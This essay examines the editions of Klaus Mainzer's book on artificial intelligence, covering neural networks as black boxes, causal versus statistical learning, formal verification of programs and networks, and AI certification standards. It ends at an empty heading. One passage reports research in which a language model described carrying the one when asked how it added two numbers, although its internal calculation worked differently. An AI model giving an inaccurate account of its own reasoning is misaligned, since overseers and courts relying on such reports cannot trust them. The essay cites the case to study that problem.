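# The later editions and English translation of Klaus Mainzer's "Künstliche Intelligenz – Wann übernehmen die Maschinen?"

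## The book and its editions from 2016 to 2026

*Künstliche Intelligenz – Wann übernehmen die Maschinen?* ("Artificial Intelligence – When Will the Machines Take Over?") is a short popular book by the German philosopher of science Klaus Mainzer. Springer published it in 2016 in Technik im Fokus, a series of compact introductions to technology. A second German edition and translations into English and Chinese followed, and a third German edition appeared in 2026.

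Mainzer, born in 1947, studied mathematics, physics and philosophy at Münster and received his doctorate there in 1973. He became a professor at Konstanz in 1981 and at Augsburg in 1988, where he was founding director of an institute for interdisciplinary computer science. In 2008 he moved to the chair of philosophy and philosophy of science at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). These dates come from Springer's page for his *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019). From 2012 to 2014 he built up TUM's Munich Center for Technology in Society. According to TUM's *Books* page, he is now an Emeritus of Excellence at the university and president of the European Academy of Sciences and Arts.

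### The first edition

Mainzer (2016), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, criticises the usual definition of AI as the simulation of intelligent human thinking and acting. He argues that nobody has defined intelligent human thinking, and that the definition makes humans the yardstick although evolution has produced many organisms with different degrees of intelligence. He adds that technical systems already run much of civilisation in ways quite unlike ours. Following Einstein, who defined time as what a clock measures, he proposes a working definition that depends only on measurable quantities: a system is intelligent if it can solve problems independently and efficiently. Its degree of intelligence depends on how autonomous it is, how complex the problem is and how efficient the procedure is.

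By this definition, a self-driving car has some degree of intelligence, as do a wolf, a stick insect, a self-regulating power grid and a factory that rearranges its production to suit an online order. The definition doesn't require consciousness. It also changes the title question, because if there is no single thing called intelligence, there is no single point at which machines overtake people. Machines surpassed people long ago in storage capacity and calculation speed, but may lag in other areas.

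The comparison with the clock is weaker than it looks, because a clock gives one number while Mainzer's definition requires three, for autonomy, complexity and efficiency. His introduction has no rule for combining them, so the definition does not settle whether a brilliant chess program that has to be switched on is more intelligent than a robot vacuum cleaner that navigates a flat on its own for months. As Mainzer points out, computer scientists have exact measures of complexity and efficiency. Engineers have graded the autonomy of cars, but he offers no comparable scale for autonomy in general.

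In the preface, dated September 2015, Mainzer writes that supercomputers, however fast they become, change nothing in the logical and mathematical foundations, an insight he calls essential and surprising. His chapter on logic describes how a program can prove that a formula always holds. The program assumes that it does not, then cancels contradictory parts against each other until only a contradiction remains. For propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if–then", this procedure always ends, although with the methods known when he wrote, the computing time grew exponentially with the size of the formula. Predicate logic adds "for all" and "there is", and no procedure can decide all of its formulas, so the program may run for ever. In the second edition's version of the chapter, Mainzer (2019) writes that machines can speed up decisions but, like human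 intelligence, remain subject to the limits of logical decidability.

The theorem is sound, but it applies to people as well as machines, so it does not by itself imply that machines will stay behind people. A program might be subject to all these limits and still do better than any human at the problems people care about.

After discussing the limits, Mainzer calls the book a plea for *Technikgestaltung*, the deliberate shaping of technology towards chosen purposes. He writes that AI must prove itself as a service in society, and that this is its ethical yardstick. The sentence about service appears in the prefaces of both 2015 and 2019. Mainzer does not settle in the introduction who should judge whether the service is good enough.

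### The editions compared

The first edition has 239 numbered pages, according to the library record for Mainzer's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2016), which dates from 10 May of that year. According to Springer, the second edition came out as an e-book in 2018 with the copyright year 2019, and the English edition in 2019 with the copyright year 2020, which is why citations give different years for both.

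| Text | Publication | Length | Preface | Additions and changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | 2016 | IX + 239 pages | September 2015 | Ten chapters |
| Second edition | E-book 13 December 2018, paperback 22 January 2019 | XI + 291 pages | August 2018, followed by that of 2015 | Section 10.3 on quantum computing; chapter 11 on the safety of AI; chapter 12 on responsibility |
| English edition | E-book 14 October 2019, paperback 24 October 2019 | XI + 279 pages | June 2019 | Rewritten foreword; longer sections 3.4 and 11.1; no further-reading list or indexes |
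| Chinese translation | 2022 | Not given by TUM or the Academy | Not given | Not given |
| Third edition | 2026 | Not given by TUM or the Academy | Not given | Announced themes: explanation and decision, energy efficiency, quantum computing |

The second edition is 52 pages longer than the first. Nearly all of the growth comes from the new quantum section, 10.3 (about eleven pages), chapter 11 (21 pages) and chapter 12 (13 pages). In chapters 1 to 8, every numbered section begins on the same page as in 2016, and only the reference lists of chapters 7 and 8 have moved, by one page each. Chapter 9 starts two pages later, but the spacing of its sections is unchanged. The old sections on superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses human abilities) and technology design now come after the quantum section, and their lengths have changed by no more than a page.

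Page numbers can hide small revisions, so the wording is a better test. Someone did go over the chapters before the new material, since the 2019 edition adds a comma that was missing after "versucht" in the introduction. But the introduction still has "weitgehen" for "weitgehend" and a sentence missing its "ich", and it still gives 8 January 2016 as the access date for the website of a German AI research centre. Both editions also contain the same factual errors. They credit the algebra program "MACSYMAL" to "J. Moser", when it should be Macsyma and Joel Moses. They call Ada Lovelace the life partner of Charles Babbage, though she was his collaborator, and they place Karel Čapek's robots in a 1923 novel instead of a 1920 play.

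The end of the introduction shows most clearly that Mainzer extended the book without rewriting it. There he summarizes the book chapter by chapter. In both the 2016 and 2019 editions, the summary ends with chapter 10 and the demand that AI prove itself as a service, so the 2019 version leaves out chapters 11 and 12. Readers of the second edition therefore find the definition, the history and the confident opening unchanged, and reach the doubts about safety only after page 244.

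Mainzer reprinted the old preface in full and put one new paragraph, dated August 2018, in front of it. In it he announces the section on quantum computing and says that security and responsibility now come to the fore alongside innovation. He writes that people need more explanation of machine learning and a clearer attribution of causes and effects to settle ethical and legal questions about self-driving cars or medicine. He also describes a global contest of social systems in which AI will be decisive and Europe will have to stand for its moral values as well as its technology.

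### The English edition

For the English edition, *Artificial intelligence* (Mainzer, 2020), Mainzer replaced both prefaces with one foreword, dated June 2019, and revised their content. Some of the changes are small. In 2015 he had written that research and medicine use intelligent algorithms to discover new laws and insights; in the foreword he wrote that they discover "correlations and patterns". He also removed the reference to Moore's law, the observation that computing capacity doubles at regular intervals.

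The larger changes prepare for chapter 11. Mainzer now describes current machine learning as statistical learning with a rapidly growing number of parameters, which produces black boxes, systems whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe but whose inner workings nobody can explain in detail. He wants it replaced by causal learning, which identifies what causes what rather than which things occur together. He also calls the book a plea for verification, which in the strict case means a formal proof that a program meets its specification, and for certification, a recognised body's confirmation that a system meets a standard. The German prefaces use neither word. Both seem to come from work he mentions in the foreword, namely a 2019 Volkswagen Foundation project on whether software can be responsible and a roadmap for certifying AI that he worked on with the economics ministry and the German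 standards institute DIN. The foreword also adds a concern about energy. Mainzer writes that meeting AI's "immense need of energy" must not harm the environment, and he hopes computers modelled on the energy-efficient brain will reduce that need.

Mainzer was already suspicious of mere correlation before any of these texts appeared. According to the description of his 2014 book *Die Berechnung der Welt*, which TUM reproduces, "correlation" instead of "justification" is the motto of a new way of thinking, and Mainzer responds by recommending a return to theories and laws. In the 2019 foreword, he therefore added an existing concern to a book that had been more optimistic about learning algorithms.

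Springer calls the English edition a translation, but its body text appears to have been expanded in the parts on proof and black boxes only. According to the tables of contents, most sections stay within a page of their German length, but section 3.4, on automatic proofs, grows from about fifteen pages to seventeen, and section 11.1, on neural networks as black boxes, from eleven to fourteen. Springer also counts 57 illustrations in the English edition, against 50 in the second German one. The publisher's page for Mainzer's *Artificial intelligence* (2019) adds to the old description a sentence saying that besides causal learning the book analyses procedures of testing and verification. The introduction still stops at chapter 10 and still has the access date of January 2016.

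The English translation is poorly written. Most paragraphs can be followed in outline, but the details are unreliable. The oddest errors are in the history chapter. Leonardo da Vinci's designs for *Automaten*, meaning self-moving machines, become "construction plans for vending machines". The *Spielautomaten* of the Baroque, clockwork devices of the kind that led to mechanical piano players, become "slot machines", the word's modern meaning, so a reader could conclude that eighteenth-century weavers took their technology from gambling machines.

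Alan Turing's sample chess problem is also mistranslated. In the German, a player with only a king left asks the other side for its move. In the English, the rook is a "tower", the polite German "you" becomes "they", and the final question is "How do you draw?", which in chess refers to a tied game. The English references list a collection of Turing's writings, *Schriften*, as "Fonts".

These are comic and mostly harmless. Others touch the argument:

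- In the German introduction, automatic proofs help to make computer programs secure (*sichern*). In the English they "help save computer programs", and the book's first hint of verification disappears.
- The German says that machines did not need consciousness, as humans have it, to surpass people in speed and storage. The English reads: "There was no such thing as 'consciousness' as necessary for humans."
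- *Technikgestaltung*, the central term of the plea, is "technology design" in the foreword and "technical design" in the introduction.
- In the worked example of a logical proof, the German lists the three clauses ¬A ∨ B, ¬B and A, which cannot all be true. The English list has A ∨ B for the first of them. With A true and B false all three then hold, and the contradiction that the example is meant to produce is gone, though an attentive reader can restore the missing "not" from the formula just before.

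The most serious case is in the new foreword. "In general, statistical correlations cannot be replaced by causal explanations," Mainzer writes there, and two sentences later he concludes that causal learning must therefore overcome statistical learning. As printed, the premise works against the conclusion, because there would be little point in demanding that causal explanations replace correlations if they could not. He must have meant that correlations cannot replace causal explanations, and everything around the sentence supports that reading. Neither German preface has a counterpart to check it against, and the title and copyright pages name no translator, so the slip may be in Mainzer's own English or in a translation of a German draft. Where a German text exists, it is worth checking before quoting the English edition on a point of argument.

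### The Chinese translation and the third edition

Tsinghua University Press in Beijing published the Chinese translation, 人工智能 ("Artificial intelligence"), in 2022. The European Academy had announced the translation in December 2021, in its entry for Mainzer's *Artificial Intelligence. When do Machines take over?* (2021). TUM lists it under the English edition, but this does not show whether the translators worked from the English or the German.

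Two of the public notices about the third edition are misleading. On 3 August 2026 the Academy listed it in English, as the third edition of Mainzer's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Academy evidently translated only the title, since the e-book's ISBN is the one TUM gives for the German book. There is no sign yet of a second English edition.

The chapter list in TUM's entry is almost certainly the wrong one, so it is no evidence about the contents in 2026. None of its eleven chapters covers safety or responsibility, but this does not show that Mainzer cut what he added in 2019, because the same list accompanies the 2016 library record. The list does not match even the printed first edition, since it has separate chapters on autonomous cars and intelligent factories, which the book covers in a single chapter on infrastructure. Springer probably wrote the list before the first edition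 took its final shape and has passed it on ever since.

The third edition has a new description. According to TUM, the book follows AI from the early symbolic approaches, which worked with explicit rules, to neural networks, and presents it as more than the statistical optimisation of data. In this account, AI is beginning to explain and decide, to simulate the energy efficiency of the human brain and to combine with quantum computing. Mainzer had published books on the last two themes in the meantime, on quantum computers in 2020 and on brain-like computing in 2025. The claim that AI is beginning to explain marks a change of tone from 2019, when he demanded that machine learning get beyond statistics and start to do so. The 2026 description does not mention black boxes, verification or certification, though a publisher's paragraph is too short for the omission to mean much. It closes with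 the same promise as in 2016, that people can shape AI so that it serves them.

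## Neural networks as black boxes and the call for causal learning

Chapter 11, new in the second edition, begins with a section whose title calls neural networks a black box. The problem lies in how a network arrives at its numbers, even though its owner can print out every one of them.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a much simplified model of a brain. Each artificial neuron receives numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. The weights represent the strength of the connections between nerve cells, and the network learns by changing these weights.

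Take a single neuron that determines how hard a car brakes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). It has two inputs, the closeness of an obstacle and the speed of the car, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the weights start at 0.2 for closeness and 0.4 for speed. The first training example is an obstacle right ahead (1) at half speed (0.5), and the correct answer is full braking (1). The neuron's output is

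0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4

so the error is 0.6. The training program now adds to each weight half the error times that weight's input. (The half is a step size, which the programmer chooses.) The closeness weight rises by 0.3 to 0.5, and the speed weight by 0.15 to 0.55. With the same obstacle the output is now 0.775 and the error 0.225, and another round brings the error down to about 0.08. The rule moves the weights in the direction in which the squared error falls fastest, so the input that contributed more gets the larger correction.

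Practical networks have many neurons in several layers, and the program can compare only the last layer's output with the correct answer. Mainzer (2025), in *Grenzen der KI*, describes the usual solution, backpropagation, in which the program calculates the error at each output neuron and traces it back through the layers, correcting weights until the error is negligible.

Even in the braking example, a perfect score doesn't determine the weights. Weights of 1 and 0 give the right answer, and so do weights of 0 and 2. But if the car rolls towards the same obstacle at a tenth of full speed, the first pair still produces full braking, while the second produces only 0.2 and the car may hit the obstacle. The reason is easy to see with only two weights, since the second pair ignores distance. Nobody can find such a reason among a billion weights, because each weight affects many decisions and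 each decision depends on a great many weights. The computer scientist Becker-Asano told the Humboldt Foundation (2022) that engineers can take a snapshot of a network at the moment it makes a mistake, but find only "a load of data".

Mainzer makes the same point in terms of physics. In the 2025 chapter, he writes that statistical laws allow general statements about how a whole network behaves and whether its training converges, but that a network can have too many parameters for anyone to identify local causes. This is a bit like knowing the temperature of a gas without being able to follow any one molecule.

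### AlphaGo and deep learning in the later texts

The first edition came out just as networks of this kind were becoming famous. Silver (2016) reported in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol* on 13 March 2016 that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had won the first three games of a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Experts had expected computers to take longer to beat top Go players, because the game is far more complex than chess and good players rely heavily on intuition. Mainzer had finished his book around the turn of the year, too early to include the match, but he had more than two years to add it for the second edition.

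There is no sign that Mainzer added AlphaGo or a new account of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, to the later editions. In both the second edition and the English edition, the history chapter stops at the expert systems of the 1980s, and neither contents list names AlphaGo or deep learning. Springer's keywords for both editions include Watson, IBM's question-answering system, and the early chatbot ELIZA, but not AlphaGo. Section 7.2, on neural networks and learning algorithms, fills pages 104 to 125 in both German editions, which leaves room for a replaced sentence or two but hardly for a new account of deep learning. Section 11.1 had enough space for one. Whether AlphaGo appears there, or in a revised sentence of 7.2, remains unverified because both sections are behind Springer's paywall.

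Mainzer knew about deep learning and explained it in a lecture at the Catholic Academy in Bavaria on 14 May 2019, published in Rust and Mainzer (2020), *Die Zukunft der Medizin*. He said the "depth" is simply the number of layers. In his example, the first layer distinguishes coloured pixels, the second joins them into corners and edges, the third assembles parts of faces and the fourth whole faces. The mathematics had existed since the 1980s, and only the computing power was new. The lecture doesn't mention AlphaGo either. If he saw deep learning as an old method on faster machines, he had little reason to rewrite chapter 7, though this is a guess about his motives.

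### From correlation to cause

The argument of section 11.1 has to be put together from the texts around it. The prefaces and Springer's description give its outline, and the 2019 lecture shows how Mainzer filled it in at the time. It has three premises:

1. Machine learning, as practised today, finds correlations in data.
2. A correlation does not explain anything.
3. Nobody can settle who is responsible for a harm without knowing what caused it.

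Mainzer concluded from these premises in the 2018 preface that more explanation was needed. In the later English foreword, he drew the stronger conclusion that statistical learning "must be overcome by causal learning".

The lecture also makes clear what Mainzer meant by the garbled sentence in that foreword. He had told his audience a month earlier that every beginner in statistics knows correlations cannot replace causal explanations.

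In the lecture, he used the example of a cancer drug, saying that if tumours tend to shrink in patients who take a substance, this does not guarantee a lasting medicine. He gave no figures, but invented ones can show why. Suppose that 200 patients have tumours, half early and half advanced. Early tumours shrink in 70 per cent of cases and advanced ones in 20 per cent, whether or not patients take the substance. But doctors prefer to give it to patients with early tumours.

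| Tumours that shrank | Early | Advanced | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors chose to give the substance | 56 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 60 of 100 |
| Doctors chose not to | 14 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 30 of 100 |
| Coin toss: substance | 35 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 45 of 100 |
| Coin toss: no substance | 35 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 45 of 100 |

In the first two rows the substance appears to double a patient's chances. The stage of the tumour is a common cause: it influences both who gets the substance and whose tumour shrinks. In the last two rows a coin decides who gets it. This is an intervention, which cuts the link between stage and treatment, and the advantage disappears. Statisticians write the difference as

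P(shrinks | takes it) = 0.60

P(shrinks | do(takes it)) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.45

where "do" means that someone has imposed the treatment and not merely observed it. A neural network with the first two rows as training data would predict quite well which patients will improve, as long as doctors keep their habits. It would give bad advice on whether to prescribe the substance. So the second premise is right wherever people want to act on what a machine has found.

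Causal learning is a harder remedy than the word "overcome" suggests. In the 2025 chapter, Mainzer defines it as deriving a causal model from observations, measurements and interventions, and adds that it requires further assumptions about laws and structure. In the table, for example, a statistician who had recorded the stage of each tumour could calculate the 45 per cent from the first two rows alone, without any coin tossing, but only by assuming that stage is the only common cause. That assumption has to come from medicine because the numbers don't establish it. In the 2019 lecture, Mainzer conceded that much research was still needed before software could discover an explanatory model in biochemical data by itself.

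The first premise is too sweeping. AlphaGo is a good counterexample, because it learned partly by playing against itself. Trying a move and seeing who wins is an intervention, though only in a small world with fully known rules. In the same lecture, Mainzer illustrates this type of learning, called reinforcement learning, with a robot that looks for a path and gets regular feedback on its progress. Roads and tumours have no such complete set of known rules, and trial and error on them is dangerous. Mainzer asks how many real accidents it would take to train a self-driving car. That is a strong objection to learning by experiment in traffic, but it differs from the claim that machines only find correlations.

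In *Statistisches und kausales Lernen im Machine Learning*, Mainzer (2024) calls statistical learning a form of weak AI that even simple organisms achieve, and causal learning a first step towards strong AI. His example of a simple organism in the lecture is a worm that learns to shrink back from danger. This ranking fits badly with the working definition of intelligence in his book, which does not mention causes. Under that definition, a statistical program that solves harder problems than a causal one, with less help, would count as more intelligent.

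### Does responsibility depend on the inner workings?

The third premise is true in one sense and doubtful in another. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, a court needs to know whether the car's software caused the collision, that is, whether the pedestrian would have been hurt if the software had worked properly. The *Method* page of CERTAIN, a European research centre for trusted AI, includes questions about what would have happened otherwise among the uses of causal models. But the court needs a causal model of the accident, which doesn't have to include the network's billion weights.

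Courts have always judged drivers without knowing which neurons fired before they failed to brake. Software is in one respect easier to examine than a person, because an investigator can feed the recorded sensor data back into it, change the colour of the pedestrian's coat and see whether the car now brakes. The law also does not always require proof of fault. In Germany the keeper of a car is generally liable for the injuries it causes, whoever made the mistake. Under the EU's 2024 product liability directive, courts must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant can show that the defect or link is likely. The directive covers software and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

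Some liability cases do depend on how the network works internally. Klimczak and Petersen, the editors of a volume on AI, write that black-box decisions bring considerable legal problems, and discrimination is a good example. If a bank's network rejects a woman's loan application, changing the sex on the form may not change the result, because the network can infer her sex from her other entries. A test of inputs and outputs could therefore miss the discrimination. Negligence is also difficult, because the court must decide whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the failure, though the evidence may be in the company's files rather than in the network's weights. In his dissertation on accountability, Marc Hauer divides software development into stages and looks for ways to inspect and audit each one. So Mainzer's premise holds for some kinds of liability, but he states it for all of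 them.

Causal learning would not by itself open the black box. If a network with a billion weights learned the true causes of tumour growth, it would contain a causal model of tumours but not of itself, and its weights would be as hard to read as before. A purely statistical model, on the other hand, can be perfectly transparent, as the neuron with two weights was. Marco Huber's team at the University of Stuttgart tried to make networks traceable with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. This method can explain a network without any causal learning, though the tree may only approximate the network.

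Mainzer's conclusion makes more sense if the causal model replaces the network, or at least supervises it. A doctor can read and criticise a causal diagram with ten variables, but for a camera image with millions of pixels, someone would first have to find the variables. Mainzer's other writings are more cautious on this point than the foreword. In both the lecture and the 2025 chapter, he wants to combine causal learning with computer-checked proofs, and in the chapter he proposes connecting machine learning with both rather than abandoning it.

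### What researchers can now explain

Since 2019, researchers have begun to intervene inside networks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a pattern of activity that represented Texas, an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". As with the coin toss in the tumour example, the researchers changed one thing and observed the effect. They had found a local cause in a network far larger than the ones Mainzer had in mind.

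The box is still only partly open. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only part of what the model was doing. Mainzer's statement that nobody knows in detail what goes on inside such networks was still mostly true in 2025, but the stronger claim that no local causes can be identified was not.

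The same work gives reason for caution about the claim in the third edition's description that AI is beginning to explain. The researchers had the model add 36 and 59. Internally, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. The explanation was fluent and plausible, but it was wrong about the model's own calculation. A court that relied on such explanations would not have reliable evidence of how a model had reached its answer.

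Causal reasoning about the outside world is a separate ability, and Mainzer has recently judged ChatGPT too harshly on it. In the 2025 chapter he writes that logical and causal thinking are foreign to ChatGPT and that it cannot do the simplest mathematics, but language models now solve open problems in mathematics. Mainzer had himself warned against categorical limits in an earlier *Grenzen der KI* (Mainzer and Kahle 2022). He and Kahle recalled that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus listed in 1972 what computers could not do, and that neural networks later overcame many of these limits.

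Hanna Dettki and colleagues tested causal reasoning in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us? Even Better?* (2025). They gave people and four language models the same problems, in which two causes could bring about one effect, and asked how likely one of the three was, given the others. GPT-4o and Claude often came closer than the human participants to the answers derived from probability theory, while the older GPT-3.5 did badly. But the experimenters had already stated what causes what in these problems. Mainzer calls reasoning from a given causal model causal inference. The task he set for AI in 2019 was causal learning, which would mean finding the model itself.

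## Testing, formal proof and certification of AI programs

Mainzer's remedy for black boxes combines causal learning with checking programs, by tests or, better, by mathematical proof. Program checking became prominent only in the English translation, where Mainzer added a plea for verification and certification to the foreword and Springer added a matching sentence to its description of the book.

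At least some of the new material seems to be in section 3.4, on automatic proofs. The reference list of chapter 3 fits on one page in German, but in English it has 28 entries and takes up three or four pages. The English list includes a handbook for Coq, a proof assistant (a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step), a case study on verifying hardware with Coq, and two books from 2018 that Mainzer wrote or co-edited, which the first edition cannot have cited. The same works appear in the references and notes of Mainzer's *From Proof Theory to Machine Learning*, lecture slides from 2019 that move from Coq to the hardware example and then to neural networks. The slides are probably the best guide to what he added, though they are not the book's text. He continued to work on the subject afterwards, and *Wie sicher ist KI?* ("How safe is AI?"), a conference paper (Mainzer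 2020), has almost the same title as chapter 11.

### Tests and proofs

In the slides, Mainzer ranks ways of checking software by their accuracy. Ad hoc testing ranks lowest. Model-based testing is more systematic. A tool generates inputs from a model of the system's design, compares each output with what the model allows, and stops with the verdict "fail" at the first forbidden one. Theorem proving ranks highest. It starts from a specification, which states exactly which outputs are allowed for which inputs, and proves from the program itself that no input can produce a forbidden output.

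According to the slides, a system that passes all the generated tests "is considered to be correct". This is only a convention, because a tool can run only a limited number of tests. If a program fails with probability p in any hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. To show that by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, therefore argue that testing is not enough where people need very high confidence, and that engineers must also understand the system thoroughly.

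### The resolution example

A proof can cover every case without running through them all. The book's example uses resolution, a method that J. A. Robinson proposed in 1965:

(¬A ∨ B) ∧ ¬B ∧ A

Mainzer gives the letters no meaning, but the braking car can supply one. Let A be "an obstacle is close" and B "the car brakes". Then ¬A ∨ B is the program's rule, since "no obstacle is close, or the car brakes" amounts to "if an obstacle is close, the car brakes". The other two parts, ¬B and A, describe the failure that engineers want to exclude, a close obstacle and a car that doesn't brake. The computer assumes that the rule and the failure hold together, and looks for a contradiction:

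1. It combines ¬A ∨ B with ¬B. If B is false, only ¬A can make the first clause true, so ¬A follows.
2. It combines ¬A with the remaining clause, A. They cancel each other and leave the empty clause, which Mainzer writes as ε. This is the contradiction.

So the failure cannot happen as long as the car follows the rule. A tester could also have checked this by trying all four combinations of true and false. With 300 letters there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but a proof may still need only a few steps.

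In propositional logic the method always ends, because it runs out of new clauses. Each letter is plain, negated or absent in a clause, so n letters allow at most 3ⁿ clauses worth considering. Predicate logic has no such limit. From "every number has a successor", a program can keep making statements about the successor of 0, the successor of that number, and so on. If the formula it is trying to prove is valid, the program will eventually find the contradiction. If the formula is not valid, the program may never stop, and an observer can't tell whether the search is endless or just long. Mainzer advises looking for classes of formulas where the method does end, preferably quickly.

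### Why some programs can be verified and no method verifies all

Programs raise the same difficulty. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Many other questions about programs are undecidable for the same reason. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever applies the brakes. For any program P that has nothing to do with brakes, we could write a new program that runs P and then brakes. The new program brakes exactly when P stops, so the checker would also reveal whether P stops, which is impossible. In 1953 Henry Rice proved a general result. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property.

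The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to verify. A loop that counts down from ten, for example, obviously stops. Engineers can write critical software so that its behavior stays easy to prove, and where a computer fails to find a proof, a person can supply the idea. Checking a proof is much simpler than finding one, because the proof assistant only has to confirm that each step follows a rule.

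One example is the hardware study that Mainzer uses, in which Solange Coupet-Grimal and Line Jakubiec verified part of a network switch. The switch passes data from four inputs to four outputs and has to determine which input goes first when data from two inputs is bound for the same output. They described this part in Coq twice, once as the circuit and once as the behaviour it should have. Then they split it into three modules, proved for each module that the two descriptions agree, and combined the proofs. The key step is an invariant, a relation between the two descriptions that holds at the start and after every clock cycle. The outputs therefore always agree, even on an infinite stream of data.

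Mainzer admits in the slides that such proofs have had only limited use and do not keep up with the growing complexity of industry. His example is a Paris metro line verified with Coq, although the best-known case, the driverless line 14, used a different formal method, B. Such proofs can also take a lot of work. The team that verified the operating-system kernel seL4 in 2009 wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for some 8,700 lines of code.

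### Proofs about neural networks

According to Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, conventional checks of program code can show that engineers implemented a neural network correctly, but not that it will behave correctly, because its behaviour comes from the trained parameters and the input data. A network that passes its tests may still fail in slightly different real situations.

Mainzer proposes verifying neural networks by way of automata, simple abstract machines that move from one state to another. He argues in the slides that digital neural networks are equivalent to automata and that Coq can describe automata, so Coq could "in principle" verify neural networks. Even with this equivalence, a proof needs a description of what the network should do. Engineers had such a description for the switch, and the proof compared the circuit with it. But nobody can write down which of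 all possible camera images contain a pedestrian, which is why a network has to be trained for the task.

Researchers therefore specify less, as the braking neuron illustrates. Weights of 1 for closeness and 0 for speed fitted its training example, as did weights of 0 and 2. A specification could require braking of at least 0.8 whenever closeness is at least 0.9 and speed is between 0.1 and 1. With weights of 1 and 0, the smallest possible output is 0.9, so one calculation proves that the neuron meets the specification for infinitely many inputs. With weights of 0 and 2, the smallest output is 0.2, which a verifier would report as a violation.

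Large networks are harder to verify because most of their neurons pass on a positive sum unchanged but turn a negative one into 0, and a verifier may have to treat these as separate cases. With 300 neurons there can be 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verifiers avoid checking most of these individually by calculating bounds for many cases at once and splitting a case only when the bounds are too loose. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for networks of 300 neurons from an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They proved, for example, that within stated distances and speeds a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

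Tools have improved a great deal since. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition for such verifiers every year from 2021 to 2025, can handle image networks with millions of parameters. The usual specification is robustness, meaning that the network must give a picture the same label even if every pixel changes slightly. If each of 10,000 grey pixels may stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, a proof covers 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pictures, far too many to test. But the large language models of 2025 had billions of parameters, too many for these tools to verify a whole model, and there is no formula for "gives no dangerous medical advice".

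A valid proof can leave out the case that matters. The neuron with the weights 1 and 0 meets its specification but ignores speed. If an obstacle is at closeness 0.5, the car brakes at half strength at any speed, and the specification does not cover this case. A robustness proof covers only pictures that differ slightly from one given picture, so it does not extend to the next pedestrian, to fog or to a dirty lens. If the network mistook the pedestrian in that picture for a shadow, the proof would only show that it makes the same mistake on similar pictures.

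Mainzer lists the Boeing 737 Max among the accidents that show the danger of critical systems without software verification. But the software that pushed the aircraft's nose down did what its designers had specified, based on the reading of a single faulty sensor. A proof that the software met its specification could have succeeded, but it would not have prevented the crashes.

### The German roadmap and the AI Act

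Mainzer uses "certified" in two ways. In the slides, a program is certified if someone can verify that it follows its specification, and proof assistants are the best way to check this. His work with DIN concerned certification in the more usual sense, by a recognised body.

The steering group for the roadmap that Mainzer mentions in the English foreword first met on 1 August 2019, according to DIN's *Setting the course for the AI Roadmap* (2019). Most of its 18 members came from ministries, trade associations, research institutes and companies such as Siemens, Bosch and IBM, and Mainzer was the only one listed with a university. The group had to decide the roadmap's structure and direction, while experts worked out where AI needed standards. DIN and DKE, the German standards commission for electrical engineering, published the *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* in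 November 2020. About 300 experts took part, and one of the roadmap's seven topics was quality, conformity assessment and certification.

A second edition, published in December 2022, lists more than 100 standardization needs. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations, described it as the basis for a globally recognised seal of approval for trustworthy technology. The results so far are more modest. DIN lists new committees and projects, including a risk scheme for the whole life of an AI system and specifications on explainability, on measuring uncertainty in machine learning and on testers' tools. There is also a user group on transparency in neural networks. This work relates more to Mainzer's worries about black boxes than to his hopes for formal proof.

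In September 2025 DIN published a draft German version of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, with text in German and English (DIN, *Informationstechnik*, 2025). A certificate under this standard confirms that an organisation has suitable procedures for managing AI, but not that any particular program is correct.

The German committee also contributes to European standards by bringing the German position into the joint European committee on AI, as DIN (2023) explained. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, if a company follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. But the work ran late, and the European committee put a first standard, on quality management, out for public comment only in October 2025. The next month the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems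 from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act also lets the providers of many high-risk systems assess themselves, which falls short of the certification Mainzer wanted. Self-driving cars, his favourite example, come mainly under separate laws on vehicle approval.

Mainzer expected the objection that such demands slow developers down, and he replies in the foreword that certification is "no killer of innovation, but the chance for better and sustainable AI ...". He gives no argument there, but DIN and DKE argue that standards create confidence and that open interfaces give small and medium-sized companies access to the world market. This is plausible for interfaces but less convincing for audits, since a check that costs Siemens very little can use up much of a start-up's budget. Mainzer is more candid about this in the slides,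 where he weighs accuracy against testing costs and delivery time.

### Machine-made proofs in 2026

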